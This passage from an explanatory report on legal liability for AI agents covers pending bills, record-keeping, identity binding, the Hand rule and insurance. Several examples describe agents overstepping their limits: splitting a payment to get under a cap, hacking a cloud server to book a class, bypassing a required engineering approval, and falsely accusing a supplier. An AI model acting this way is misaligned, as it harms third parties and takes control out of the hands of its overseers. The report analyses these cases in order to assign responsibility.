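Under AB 316, the cousin would still have to prove negligence or another claim, and the provider could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's share of the fault. For example, the provider could argue that the user had turned off a setting that would have saved the photos.

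A foreseeability test may still allow part of the old argument. A provider can't defend itself by saying "the agent did it on its own", but it can say "no reasonable company could have foreseen that the agent would do this", and the agent's autonomy would presumably be part of the explanation. Courts will have to distinguish the two arguments. The difference matters because the second requires the provider to explain what it tested and what it knew. A provider that never tested its agent on shared folders would struggle to show that a problem there was unforeseeable.

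### Two bills in Congress

American anti-hacking laws are hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer by itself. Dickinson Wright notes that these laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is nonetheless suing OpenAI under California's computer access law over intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and the company is contesting the suit.

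Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, to deal with this problem. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it has different tests for developers and operators. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. An operator would be covered if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. "Operator" seems to include a business that runs an agent for itself, so a sponsor could qualify. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop developers or operators.

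The test for developers seems well chosen, because it depends on what the company knew about its agent's abilities and what it did about them. Nobody would have to show that the company wanted a break-in. But the bill deals only with hacking, so it wouldn't help a person whose photos an agent deleted with the owner's valid password, or a supplier that an agent had falsely accused of fraud.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act mainly covers shopping and other consumer services. Warner released a draft in June and introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051. It is now before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Large platforms would have to let in registered agents that their users had authorized. The June draft defines a large platform as one with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, according to Goodman (2026) in *Senator Warner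 Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*.

In return, agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty, according to a summary of the draft *AI AGENT Act* (2026) from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. In practice their providers would have to meet it. An agent couldn't favor its provider at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep records of its actions in real time, and it couldn't pass its authority to another agent without express permission. Providers that broke the rules could face civil penalties, and the Federal Trade Commission could remove them from its register.

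Users couldn't waive these duties, which would be a large change from today's contracts. A provider could still require customers to monitor their accounts, but it couldn't use its terms to excuse an agent that steered them toward the provider's own products. Goodman warns that keeping an agent loyal, and checking that it stays loyal, is technically very hard, so a provider could sincerely promise loyalty without being able to deliver it.

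Loyalty to the user also doesn't protect outsiders, and could make things worse for them. A bookkeeping agent that cared only about its owner's interests might delay every supplier's payment for as long as it could. Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than they expected, the bill doesn't determine who pays the difference. It also doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's own browser, as Perplexity's shopping assistant did on Amazon.

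### "We can't see every deployment"

Providers can reasonably argue that they can't know what is going on in each customer's life or business. A model developer has no way of knowing that a firm's renovation ended in May and that the cleaning company should have stopped sending bills. A customer may also have good reasons not to let a provider read its accounts. If the provider had to answer for every bad payment, it would need to inspect all its customers' affairs or forbid most payments.

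The argument is strongest for a downloaded model, which its developer can't observe. It is much weaker for a service operator, whose own computers carry out the agent's actions. Meta's Sentinel checks everything Muse sends to the internet, which shows that a provider can supervise an agent without having a person read its users' mail. Anthropic's consumer terms also let the company suspend a user's access without notice, and an earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* allowed suspension to prevent a credible risk of harm to a third party. A company with this power should use it when it can see that an agent is doing serious damage.

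A provider can also make its product safer without observing individual customers. A carmaker knows that its customers will need to brake, wherever they drive. A harness maker can expect some users to forget to set a daily spending limit, so it can include one by default. A model developer can test thousands of ordinary mandates before release and publish how often the model oversteps them.

### "The customer chose the access"

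The other main argument is that customers decide what an agent can reach. OpenAI's terms for dots begin with this point, and it is a good one if the customer has real choices. An owner who removes an approval gate, connects the main bank account and ignores a clear warning has taken on risks that the provider tried to prevent, so the provider shouldn't have to pay for all the consequences.

Customers sometimes have less choice than they seem to. If a product can read email only with full access to the mailbox, including the power to delete messages, the customer must accept that power or do without the agent. The customer also can't choose how the model will use its access. Suppose the customer sets a limit of $500 per payment, and the agent pays a $700 invoice in two parts of $350. The customer chose the bank account and the limit, but didn't choose an agent that gets around limits. The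 model developer should answer for that tendency if it knew about it or should have found it in testing. The harness maker should answer for a limit that is so easy to avoid, especially if it advertised the limit as a safeguard.

One useful test is whether a reasonable change by the provider would have prevented the harm and protected all its customers. The cleaning company's bill fails this test because only the firm knew that the work had ended. The split payment passes because a check for two payments on the same invoice would protect every customer, and no single customer should have to devise that check.

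The provider's responsibility also depends on what it learns later. Suppose 50 customers report split payments to the provider on Monday, and it neither switches off payments nor warns anyone. If the bookkeeping agent makes the same mistake on Thursday night, the provider should answer for that payment much more fully than for those reported on Monday, because it could have stopped the agent and the firm's owner didn't know anything was wrong.

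## What records are needed to show who is answerable?

To decide whether the provider should have stopped Thursday's split payment, someone has to find out what the agent did, what authority it used and who already knew about the problem. An ordinary log may not contain enough information, because an unprompted payment has no accompanying request.

The log can also attribute an action to the wrong person. The FedScoop opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* warns that when an agent uses an employee's account, the log may not show whether the employee or the agent started the action. Logging software is mostly built on the assumption that an identifiable person carries out each online action, according to the workshop summary in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025).

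### What to record in place of a request

The record should include the version of the mandate in force when the agent acted. If the owner lowers the payment limit from $500 to $300 on Wednesday, anyone investigating Tuesday's $450 payment needs to know that the limit was still $500. The record should also show who granted the authority. A World Bank specialist quoted in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* recommends that every grant identify this person or organization, along with whom the agent represents, what the agent may do, how long the authority lasts and whether the agent can pass it on.

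The record should also include what triggered the agent, because this helps show how much the agent decided for itself. If an email triggered it, an investigator should find out who sent the email.

The harness should also save the evidence the agent weighed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* recommends recording where important inputs came from, when the agent retrieved them and which agent used them. For the bookkeeping agent, this means keeping a copy of the invoice as it looked that night, since somebody might later delete the email. The harness can also save the agent's own explanation, but only as a claim to check.

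The records should also show the permission the agent used and the action it took. The same article recommends that a separate policy layer decide whether to allow each action and record that decision, the policy version and any human approval. The record of the action should include a reference that other people can match, such as the bank's payment number.

Records of refused requests are as important as records of approved ones. Suppose the payment service refuses $700 at 2:03 and then makes two payments of $350 at 2:04. An auditor who can see the refusal would strongly suspect that the agent got around its limit, but without it the two payments look ordinary. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that records both refusals and approvals for this kind of reason.

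The last record needed is of any decision not to act. Without it, the owner can't tell a supplier whether the agent missed an unpaid invoice or chose to wait. This requires an entry for every wake-up, but most entries can be a single line with the time, the places the agent checked and the result.

### What public documents reveal

Public descriptions of agents are much better at explaining what agents can do than what happens when one gets something wrong. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, including 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded how clearly a reader could see each of several functions in these documents.

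| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or traces of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints placed before consequential actions | 6 | 40 |
| Independence of whoever or whatever checks the work | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 | 28 |

The large numbers in the last column come partly from strict rules. A document that promised human review counted only as partial unless it made clear when the review happened and for which actions. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, because a second attempt doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent.

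Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that suited their question, so the counts can't be projected onto agents in general. Each document had to describe at least one mechanism through which the agent acted, which partly guarantees a high count for tools. One person did the main coding, and the paper reports no completed check by a second coder. Researchers have little reason to describe a complaints procedure in a paper, although the 17 sources that weren't research papers showed the same pattern. The audit is decent evidence that outsiders can't see how to challenge an agent's action, but weak evidence about whether companies have a procedure for it, because a company may have good safeguards that it doesn't publish.

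Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages, which they call an *action path*. A product can have logging, human review and an undo button and still fail someone if these aren't linked to one another for the action that affected them.

| Stage | Question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorized what, and until when? | An agent with access to a shared calendar cancels a colleague's meeting |
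| Action | Which step changed something? | A summary leaves out the step that mattered |
| Trace | What evidence connects the authority to the result? | The log contains a message but not who authorized its recipient |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still have stopped it? | The agent asks for approval after paying |
| Validation | What independent evidence supports the result? | The same model checks its own work |
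| Recovery | What can someone undo or repair? | A programmer restores a file, but the faulty version is already public |
| Contestation | Who can challenge the action, and how? | A second traveler on a canceled booking has no way to find the record |

Shi and DiFranzo would concentrate checks on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect people who never chose to use the agent. They don't want a person involved at every stage of every action. An agent that only reads a public web page, for example, has nothing to undo.

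### Connecting an agent to a person or company

A detailed record is of limited use if nobody can tell whose agent it describes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding*, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to a license plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only for a good reason, such as a legal claim.

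An *agent ID* identifies one instance of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. Two firms may run the same model under different mandates, so the model's name isn't enough. An ID could also connect the bookkeeping agent to a second agent it asks for help, so an investigator can trace the work back to where it began. The access tokens that agents already use can't do this across services, because each token works with only one. The delegation credentials described earlier could carry some of the same information.

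Identity binding might have helped Shambaugh, who could see the account that attacked him but not the person behind it. If the code-hosting site had held a verified identity for that person, Shambaugh could at least have asked the site to pass on a complaint. But an ID helps only if the websites an agent visits recognize it, and someone who steals an ID could make an innocent person look responsible.

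Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, built a prototype with stronger protection against theft. They point out that an ordinary digital key proves only that somebody has it. Their system checks the owner's biometric data and produces a mathematical proof that the agent is running the program its owner registered. This can rule out an impostor or a swapped program, but it can't show that paying a particular bill on a particular night was a sensible use of the mandate, because the registered program can still make a bad decision.

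### Making changes to the log detectable

The firm keeps its own agent's log, so a supplier in a dispute has reason to wonder whether somebody edited it. A *tamper-evident* log makes edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built one for agents using a Merkle tree, a structure that already protects the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

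A Merkle tree relies on *hashes*. A hash is a short code computed from some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different code. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes of A and B into a new hash, and does the same for C and D. It then combines those two hashes into a single hash called the root. If anyone later changes an entry, a root recomputed from the log won't match the original.

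Someone who has the root can confirm that A is in the log using only A, the hash of B, and the combined hash of C and D, without reading the other entries. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. For 10,000 entries, the proof takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports. An agent that wakes every half hour would produce 17,520 entries in a year, and the proof for any one of them would take at most 15 hashes. A supplier could therefore check the entry for its own payment without seeing what the firm pays anyone else.

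However, anyone with full control of the computer can change an entry and rebuild the tree with a new root. Zhang's system doesn't defend against this. The usual solution is to give an outside party a copy of each root as the log grows, so that a rebuilt tree won't match the earlier copies. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a record that only the agent or its operator vouches for from one registered with an outside service.

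Even an outside copy of the log can contain false entries, and it can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. For the bookkeeping agent, the bank statement is the best check for missing entries. A payment that appears on the statement but not in the log needs an explanation.

### Where the standards stand

No finished standard covers all of this. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the work or what the user intended. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is at an early stage in addressing the subject. It declined a request for a session on it on July 6, 2026, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*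 (2026), but later held one at its San Francisco meeting, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* Such a session lets people discuss whether the IETF should take up the work, but doesn't approve a standard.

Mih and colleagues propose keeping records that show whether the agent had permission, which accountable person authorized the exact action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced the rules correctly. Their proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and it will expire after six months, on January 6, 2027, unless somebody updates it.

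The question about authorization is a poor fit for standing initiative, because nobody authorized the exact payment before the agent made it. The draft allows a record to omit answers that don't apply, so the record would have to rely on the mandate to answer the question about permission. But the draft's section on permission is still a placeholder. One of the draft's finished rules would help the bookkeeping firm's auditor. It requires software to reject an approval given afterwards but presented as given beforehand. If the agent made a payment at two in the morning and the owner approved it at breakfast, the owner couldn't present that as prior consent.

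The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published principles but no standard for agents' records. In February 2026, it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month it also sought comments on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) and received more than 600 responses. On October 27, it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

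NIST's ten principles for AI agents would give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. A small firm that wants good records now will have to choose a format itself or use the one its provider offers.

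### One payment and three readers

Suppose the bookkeeping agent starts running at 2:00 a.m. on Tuesday, January 12, 2027, under the rewritten mandate. It finds a $300 invoice from the firm's courier, due the next day, and pays it. It also finds a $450 invoice from a printer, but doesn't pay it because it isn't due until January 29. A good record would contain the following.

| Part of the record | Entry |
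|---|---|
| Mandate | Version 2, granted by the owner, in force since January 4; payment authority ends January 31 |
| Trigger | Periodic wake-up at 2:00 a.m., with no message from anyone |
| Evidence | A saved copy of the courier's invoice, and its previous invoice for $280 |
| Permission | Credential for the payment service; rule allowing listed suppliers up to $500 |
| Checks | Supplier listed; invoice not already paid; amount 7% above the last one; daily total $300 of $2,000 |
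| Action | $300 sent at 2:04 a.m., with the bank's payment number |
| Decision not to act | Printer's $450 invoice left until nearer its due date |

The owner doesn't need all of this in the morning report. The report can state that the agent paid the courier $300 because the invoice was due Wednesday, and that it left the printer's invoice for later. It should also link to the full record and explain how to stop further payments. The owner is more likely to do the review expected of a sponsor if the report is short.

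An auditor needs the full record, including the old version of the mandate and the history of the supplier list. The firm could have its software send the log's root to an outside accountant every morning. The auditor could then check the log against the accountant's copies of the root to see whether somebody changed the log later, and against the bank statement to see whether any payments are missing.

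The courier company should see only the firm's name, the invoice number, the amount, the date, the payment number, a person to contact, and a statement that an agent made the payment on the firm's behalf. It does not need to see the printer's invoice or the firm's bank balance.

Suppose the courier company calls on Friday because no money has arrived. It gives the payment number, and the office manager finds that the agent paid the account on the supplier list. The list's history shows who entered that account number and when, so the office manager knows whom to ask. If the firm had kept only the agent's summary, "paid courier, $300", it could have spent a day checking the wrong thing.

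### Privacy, and harm that stays unrepaired

These records can expose people who have nothing to do with a dispute. The invoice mailbox might contain an employee's medical expense claim, and a software company's support staff could receive a copy. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 9 of their 63 documents dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance. They recommend giving each reader a limited view of the same record, much as the courier company gets only its own payment.

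Agents can also reveal more about their users than ordinary web browsing does. Flanagan describes someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight to a job interview that accommodates a medical condition, and to keep the trip secret from their employer. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal far less. If every service sees the same agent ID, companies could combine what they know about that person. Chan and colleagues warn that weaker anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers, and conclude that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. A service can often check that an agent has permission without learning who gave it, and in those cases it shouldn't ask for that person's identity.

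Deleting records quickly protects privacy, but people may not learn about harm until the records are gone. The Australian government heard about the intrusion into its Medicare website 84 days after it happened, so a log kept for only 60 days would have been deleted by then. As Zhang notes, the EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That seems a sensible minimum for the bookkeeping agent's payment records too, although the Act doesn't class that agent as high-risk. The firm could delete unrelated emails much sooner and keep records longer if somebody raises a dispute.

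A log can also record harm in full without helping the person harmed. Shi and DiFranzo worry that companies will treat detailed logs as a substitute for accountability, leaving users to discover mistakes when it is too late to stop them. If the bookkeeping agent tells three other businesses that a supplier is a fraud, the firm may have a record of every message, when it was sent and which version of the mandate the agent was acting under, while the supplier may know only that three customers have stopped calling.

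The supplier would struggle to prove a claim without the log, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires someone who can judge the conduct and impose consequences. The firm should put a contact and a reference number on every message its agent sends to outsiders. It should also accept complaints from people who have neither, because the supplier never received the agent's messages about it. Whoever handles those complaints needs access to the record and the authority to withdraw a false accusation.

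## How should responsibility be divided in a particular case?

Once the records show what an agent did and who knew about it, people still have to decide who pays. The largest share should usually go to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. But working out who that was can take months, and an injured outsider shouldn't have to wait that long for the money. It therefore helps to decide separately who compensates the victim, who bears the final cost, and who must fix the cause. For example, a firm might compensate a customer immediately and recover half the money from its provider months later, while the provider repairs the software within a day.

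### Twenty-four copies of an invoice

Suppose the small firm never rewrote its bookkeeping agent's mandate. The agent may still pay recurring suppliers up to $500 per invoice, with no limit on the total. One night, a fault in a known supplier's billing software sends 24 more copies of a $480 invoice the firm had paid the week before, each with a new invoice number. The agent pays all 24, a total of $11,520, and each payment is within its limit.

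The firm should start by asking the supplier to return the money, as courts don't always undo software's mistakes. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led trading software to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and the court held that the trades were binding. It looked at what the programmer of the winning side's software knew when writing it, and the programmer knew of no mistake. A double payment should be easier to recover than a bad trade, because the firm got nothing in return.

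But suppose the supplier was already insolvent and the money is gone. The firm and its provider now have to decide which of them bears the loss.

### The grounds for assigning responsibility

People usually give five reasons for holding a party responsible for a loss: it controlled what happened, could have foreseen the loss, benefited from the activity, could have prevented the harm cheaply, or can afford to pay. In the case of the duplicate invoices, each reason gives some support for holding either the firm or the provider responsible.

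| Ground | The firm | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Chose the bank account, the suppliers and the $500 limit | Chose the default settings and the checks built into the software |
| Foreseeability | Knows that suppliers sometimes bill twice | Can see how often its agents pay duplicates |
| Benefit | Gets cheap bookkeeping overnight | Gets a subscription fee |
| Cost of prevention | Could set a daily cap in a few minutes | Could build in a cap for all its customers at once |
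| Ability to pay | Has little spare cash | Probably has more money, and perhaps insurance |

These grounds can conflict. Volunteers who write free software control its defaults but may have no money to pay for harm, while a large company that could easily pay may have had no control over what went wrong. If courts always made the richest party pay, people with little money would have less reason to be careful.

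Benefit and control can also point to different parties. The firm gains the most from having its bills paid overnight, but it can't retrain the model that pays them. Shapira and colleagues describe legal proposals that would hold providers responsible on the basis of benefit, by making them give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense.

A provider that tests its agent thoroughly will foresee more kinds of harm than one that doesn't. If responsibility depended only on what a provider actually knew, providers could reduce their legal risk by not testing. Courts deal with this in negligence cases by considering what a reasonable company ought to have known.

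As with the deleted family photos, it is usually enough that someone could have foreseen the type of harm. In an example from IMDA's working group, a company running a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee financial loss. Similarly, nobody at the firm or the provider may have imagined 24 copies of one invoice, but they could have foreseen a bill being paid twice, which is a very common bookkeeping mistake.

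The cost of preventing the harm is the best guide to who should bear the final loss, partly because it reflects control and foreseeability, since nobody can cheaply prevent something they can't influence or foresee. Ability to pay matters more for deciding who compensates a victim first. Who benefited is most useful as a guide when everyone took reasonable care and somebody still has to bear the loss.

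### What a payment cap is worth

The Hand rule is a way to judge whether someone should have taken a precaution. Learned Hand, an American judge, set it out in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under this rule, a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents:

cost of the precaution < (chance of the loss without it − chance with it) × size of the loss

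Herbosch (2025) explains in *Liability for AI Agents* that a party that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention costs less than what the party expects to pay for the harm.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a firm like this one has a 2% chance each year of losing $11,520 to duplicate invoices, and a daily cap on total payments would cut that chance to 0.2%. The yearly saving is then:

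(0.02 − 0.002) × $11,520 = $207.36

Setting the cap costs the firm $10 in staff time. Building it in as a default costs the provider $4 per customer. Both costs are far below $207, so both parties should have acted, but the provider could have done so more cheaply. A provider with 1,000 customers could protect them all for $4,000, while the customers would spend $10,000 to protect themselves and some would forget to set the cap.

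This conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented 2%. If a cap prevents nine out of ten such losses, it is worth the firm's $10 if the yearly chance of a loss is above about 1 in 1,000, and worth the provider's $4 if that chance is above about 1 in 2,600.

The calculation slightly overstates the saving, because with a cap of $2,000 a day the agent could still pay four duplicates, or $1,920, before it had to stop. Counting those smaller losses reduces the saving to about $173 a year. The cap would also delay some legitimate payments, but these costs would have to be very large to make it a bad idea.

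The two precautions also overlap. Once the provider builds in a cap, the remaining expected loss is about $23 a year, and a second cap of the same size would prevent very little of it. The firm needed to set its own cap only because the provider hadn't supplied one.

The Hand rule can show that both parties were careless, but it doesn't determine their shares of the loss. A $2,000 cap would have prevented $9,600 of the $11,520 loss. If the provider bears two-thirds of that $9,600 because its precaution was cheaper, it owes the firm $6,400, and the firm bears the remaining $5,120. Another judge could reasonably choose different shares.

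The firm may recover much less in practice because of the limits in the provider's contract. A product liability claim is unlikely to help instead. Herbosch notes that American product liability law consistently restricts claims for purely financial losses.

### An agent that hacks a server to book a class

The Hand rule is less useful when nobody missed an obvious precaution. IMDA's working group examined a hypothetical case like this. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. She keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by Z, a cloud company, and gives the agent access to it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything high-impact. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

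Z's service is down for maintenance at midnight, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get Alice's details. The break-in causes more downtime and makes other people's documents public. Some of those people then lose money to identity thieves. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it considered the break-in high-impact and would have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

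Alice asked her agent to make the booking, so the task is prompted. But her absence creates the same difficulty as it would for an agent acting on its own initiative.

The group found it hard to identify who had been negligent. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and constantly watching a general-purpose agent would be a heavy burden. The browser tool's supplier could point out that the tool had worked correctly. The model's developer and Company Y could have done more to train the agent not to act illegally and to test whether it would. But the group doubted that Company Y's relationship with Z or the other victims was close enough to create a duty of care. If a close relationship weren't required, the duty might extend to everyone. A court might also find that a break-in was too unlike an assistant's everyday tasks to be foreseeable.

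Some members replied that companies already know agents behave unpredictably, so a company that releases one accepts that risk. The paper includes a real example that supports them. An agent had a bug fix that needed approval from the company's head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. A company that sells agents for overnight work should expect some of them to bypass a required approval when the user is asleep.

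The group also considered the possibility that everyone had taken reasonable care and the break-in had happened anyway, but the paper doesn't recommend who should pay in that case. Company Y seems the best candidate because it decided how much freedom the agent had, earns money from the agent's work, and can spread the cost over all its customers. It could also have turned the request for Alice's confirmation into an approval gate, so that the agent gave up if she didn't answer. She might then have missed the class, but Z's other customers wouldn't have lost their money.

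### Making the sponsor or the provider pay first

The law could avoid some of this analysis by deciding in advance who must compensate a victim. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, makes the best case for starting with whoever deployed the machine, who will often be the sponsor. Otherwise, someone who would be liable for doing a job carelessly could avoid liability by having a machine do it.

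Huberman would close this gap by comparing the machine's behavior with what a reasonable person would have done. If the machine fell short, and the harm was a characteristic risk of using it for that job, the deployer would pay. The victim wouldn't have to trace the machine's decision to a human mistake. But Huberman's "deployer" can also be a distributor, so this theory would sometimes make a provider liable.

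Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from Promise Theory, an abstract account of how independent agents cooperate. Burgess reasons that whoever receives a service can decide whether to rely on it, so an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. This seems too hard on customers. The firm's owner could have refused the bookkeeping agent but might not have been able to discover its defects.

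The main objection to making the sponsor pay first is that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an agent's behavior, as *AI Agents are not ready* points out. If the sponsor always pays, the companies that could correct a model's faults have less reason to do so. *The Agent Economy* (2026) adds that sponsors would keep their agents under tight control to avoid liability. That would make the agents less useful to their sponsors, though outsiders might welcome the tighter control.

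The classic argument for charging the provider first appears in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about an exploding soda bottle. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies this reasoning to most companies that train and deploy AI.

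In the invented duplicate-invoice example, a provider that had to cover every such loss would expect to pay about $230 a year per customer without a default cap and about $27 with one, including $4 for the cap itself. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to add a cap. Its customers would each pay a little more, instead of one of them losing $11,520.

British law on self-driving vehicles takes a similar approach, according to interface, a European think tank. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself, and the law protects a user who has no effective control. But the comparison with a bookkeeping agent is imperfect, because the firm decides whom its agent may pay and how much.

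If the provider covers every loss, the firm also has less reason to read its reports or keep its supplier list up to date. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Herbosch would reduce it by preventing deployers from recovering losses caused by their own carelessness, and expecting more care from those who know more about the agent's limitations. Charging the provider first therefore works best for harms that customers can do little to prevent.

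### Letting the victim claim from both

Herbosch proposes giving outsiders a claim against both the developer and the deployer. Someone who doesn't know that an agent is involved can't protect themselves from it. Leaving them with the loss wouldn't encourage anyone to be more careful.

IMDA's working group describes a possible scheme in which the law would define a group of companies that share liability, and the victim could claim from any of them. The company that paid could then recover part of the money from the others, according to how much control each had. In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also make a developer and a deployer jointly liable if both contributed to the harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

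Shared liability also protects victims when people put some of the blame on the agent itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* studies how mock jurors divide fault. One of its comparisons starts with 15% of the fault on the AI system, 40% on the company that deployed it, 35% on the user and 10% on the victim. With that split, a victim who lost $10,000 could recover $9,000 if the company takes over the AI system's share, but only $7,500 if nobody does, because the AI system has no money.

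The main objection to dividing the cost afterwards is that it could be slow and expensive. Experts might have to examine the model's training, the harness and the sponsor's instructions, and their fees could easily exceed $11,520. For small losses, a fixed split between sponsor and provider might be better, even if it is sometimes a little unfair. Another objection is that if one party is bankrupt, the other may have to pay everything, even if it was only slightly at fault. That is harsh, but better than leaving the loss with someone who had no part in the arrangement.

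### Strict liability backed by insurance

The law could instead require payment without proof of carelessness and use insurance to make sure the money is there. *The Agent Economy* describes a version in which an insurer pays the victim and then recovers what it can from whoever is liable.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, make the best case for relying on insurance. They compare it to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building practices. With the invented figures above, an insurer would expect to pay about $230 a year for a firm without a cap and $23 for a firm with one. It could offer a discount of up to $207 for setting a cap, and most firms would take it. Dattani and Kvist founded an AI insurance company, and Trout advises it, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

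The discount works only if the insurer knows these probabilities and can check that the cap is on. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this for many AI risks, including agents that transfer funds incorrectly. They base their doubts on insurance against cyberattacks. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked good data. Insurers also relied on questionnaires that missed important details and often set prices by a customer's revenue or industry. Customers who improved their security often got no discount. When ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

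Insurance also works badly when one fault affects many customers at once. If a faulty update made a provider's agents make the same number of duplicate payments for each of 10,000 firms in one night, the losses would total $115.2 million. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

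Ordinary business insurance may soon cover AI less often. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. By April, state regulators had approved over 80% of requests for AI exclusions. Most existing policies still cover AI, largely because insurers wrote them before generative AI became common. Some insurers are instead offering AI cover, and ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?* mentions cover for an AI agent that orders too much stock.

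A firm's insurance may not cover an agent's unprompted mistake. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a business's errors and omissions cover generally applies only if someone alleges that the business did something wrong. That could exclude a case like Alice's, in which everyone may have been careful. Z's cyber insurance might cover its losses, since typical policies cover unauthorized access by either a person or a program.

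Insurance can't replace liability. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs of their AI unless the law holds them liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) treats "who pays?" as separate from who is responsible and why, and warns of moral hazard if insurance pays without anyone checking whether the agent stayed within its constraints.

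Liability and insurance together may not be enough for the largest disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that once damages would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no further financial reason to prevent greater harm. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event discussed a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability and insurance in the American nuclear industry.

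Joint liability seems the best of the four schemes for everyday harm to outsiders, with the business that ran the agent paying first. The victim can usually identify that business, and the business can pursue the provider more easily than the victim can. Insurance would help if the business can get it.

### Changing the facts

Small changes to the duplicate-invoice example can move most of the cost from one party to another. The dollar amounts below use the same invented shares as before.

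| Case | What the agent must do | Who compensates the victim | Who bears the final cost | Who must fix the cause | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original incident | Hold the repeated invoices and ask | The provider pays the firm $6,400 | Provider $6,400, firm $5,120 | Provider adds a default cap; firm sets its own until then | Both missed a cheap precaution |
| The software ignored a written cap | Stop at the cap and report | The provider pays the firm $9,600 | Provider $9,600, firm $1,920 | Provider | The provider presented the cap as enforced |
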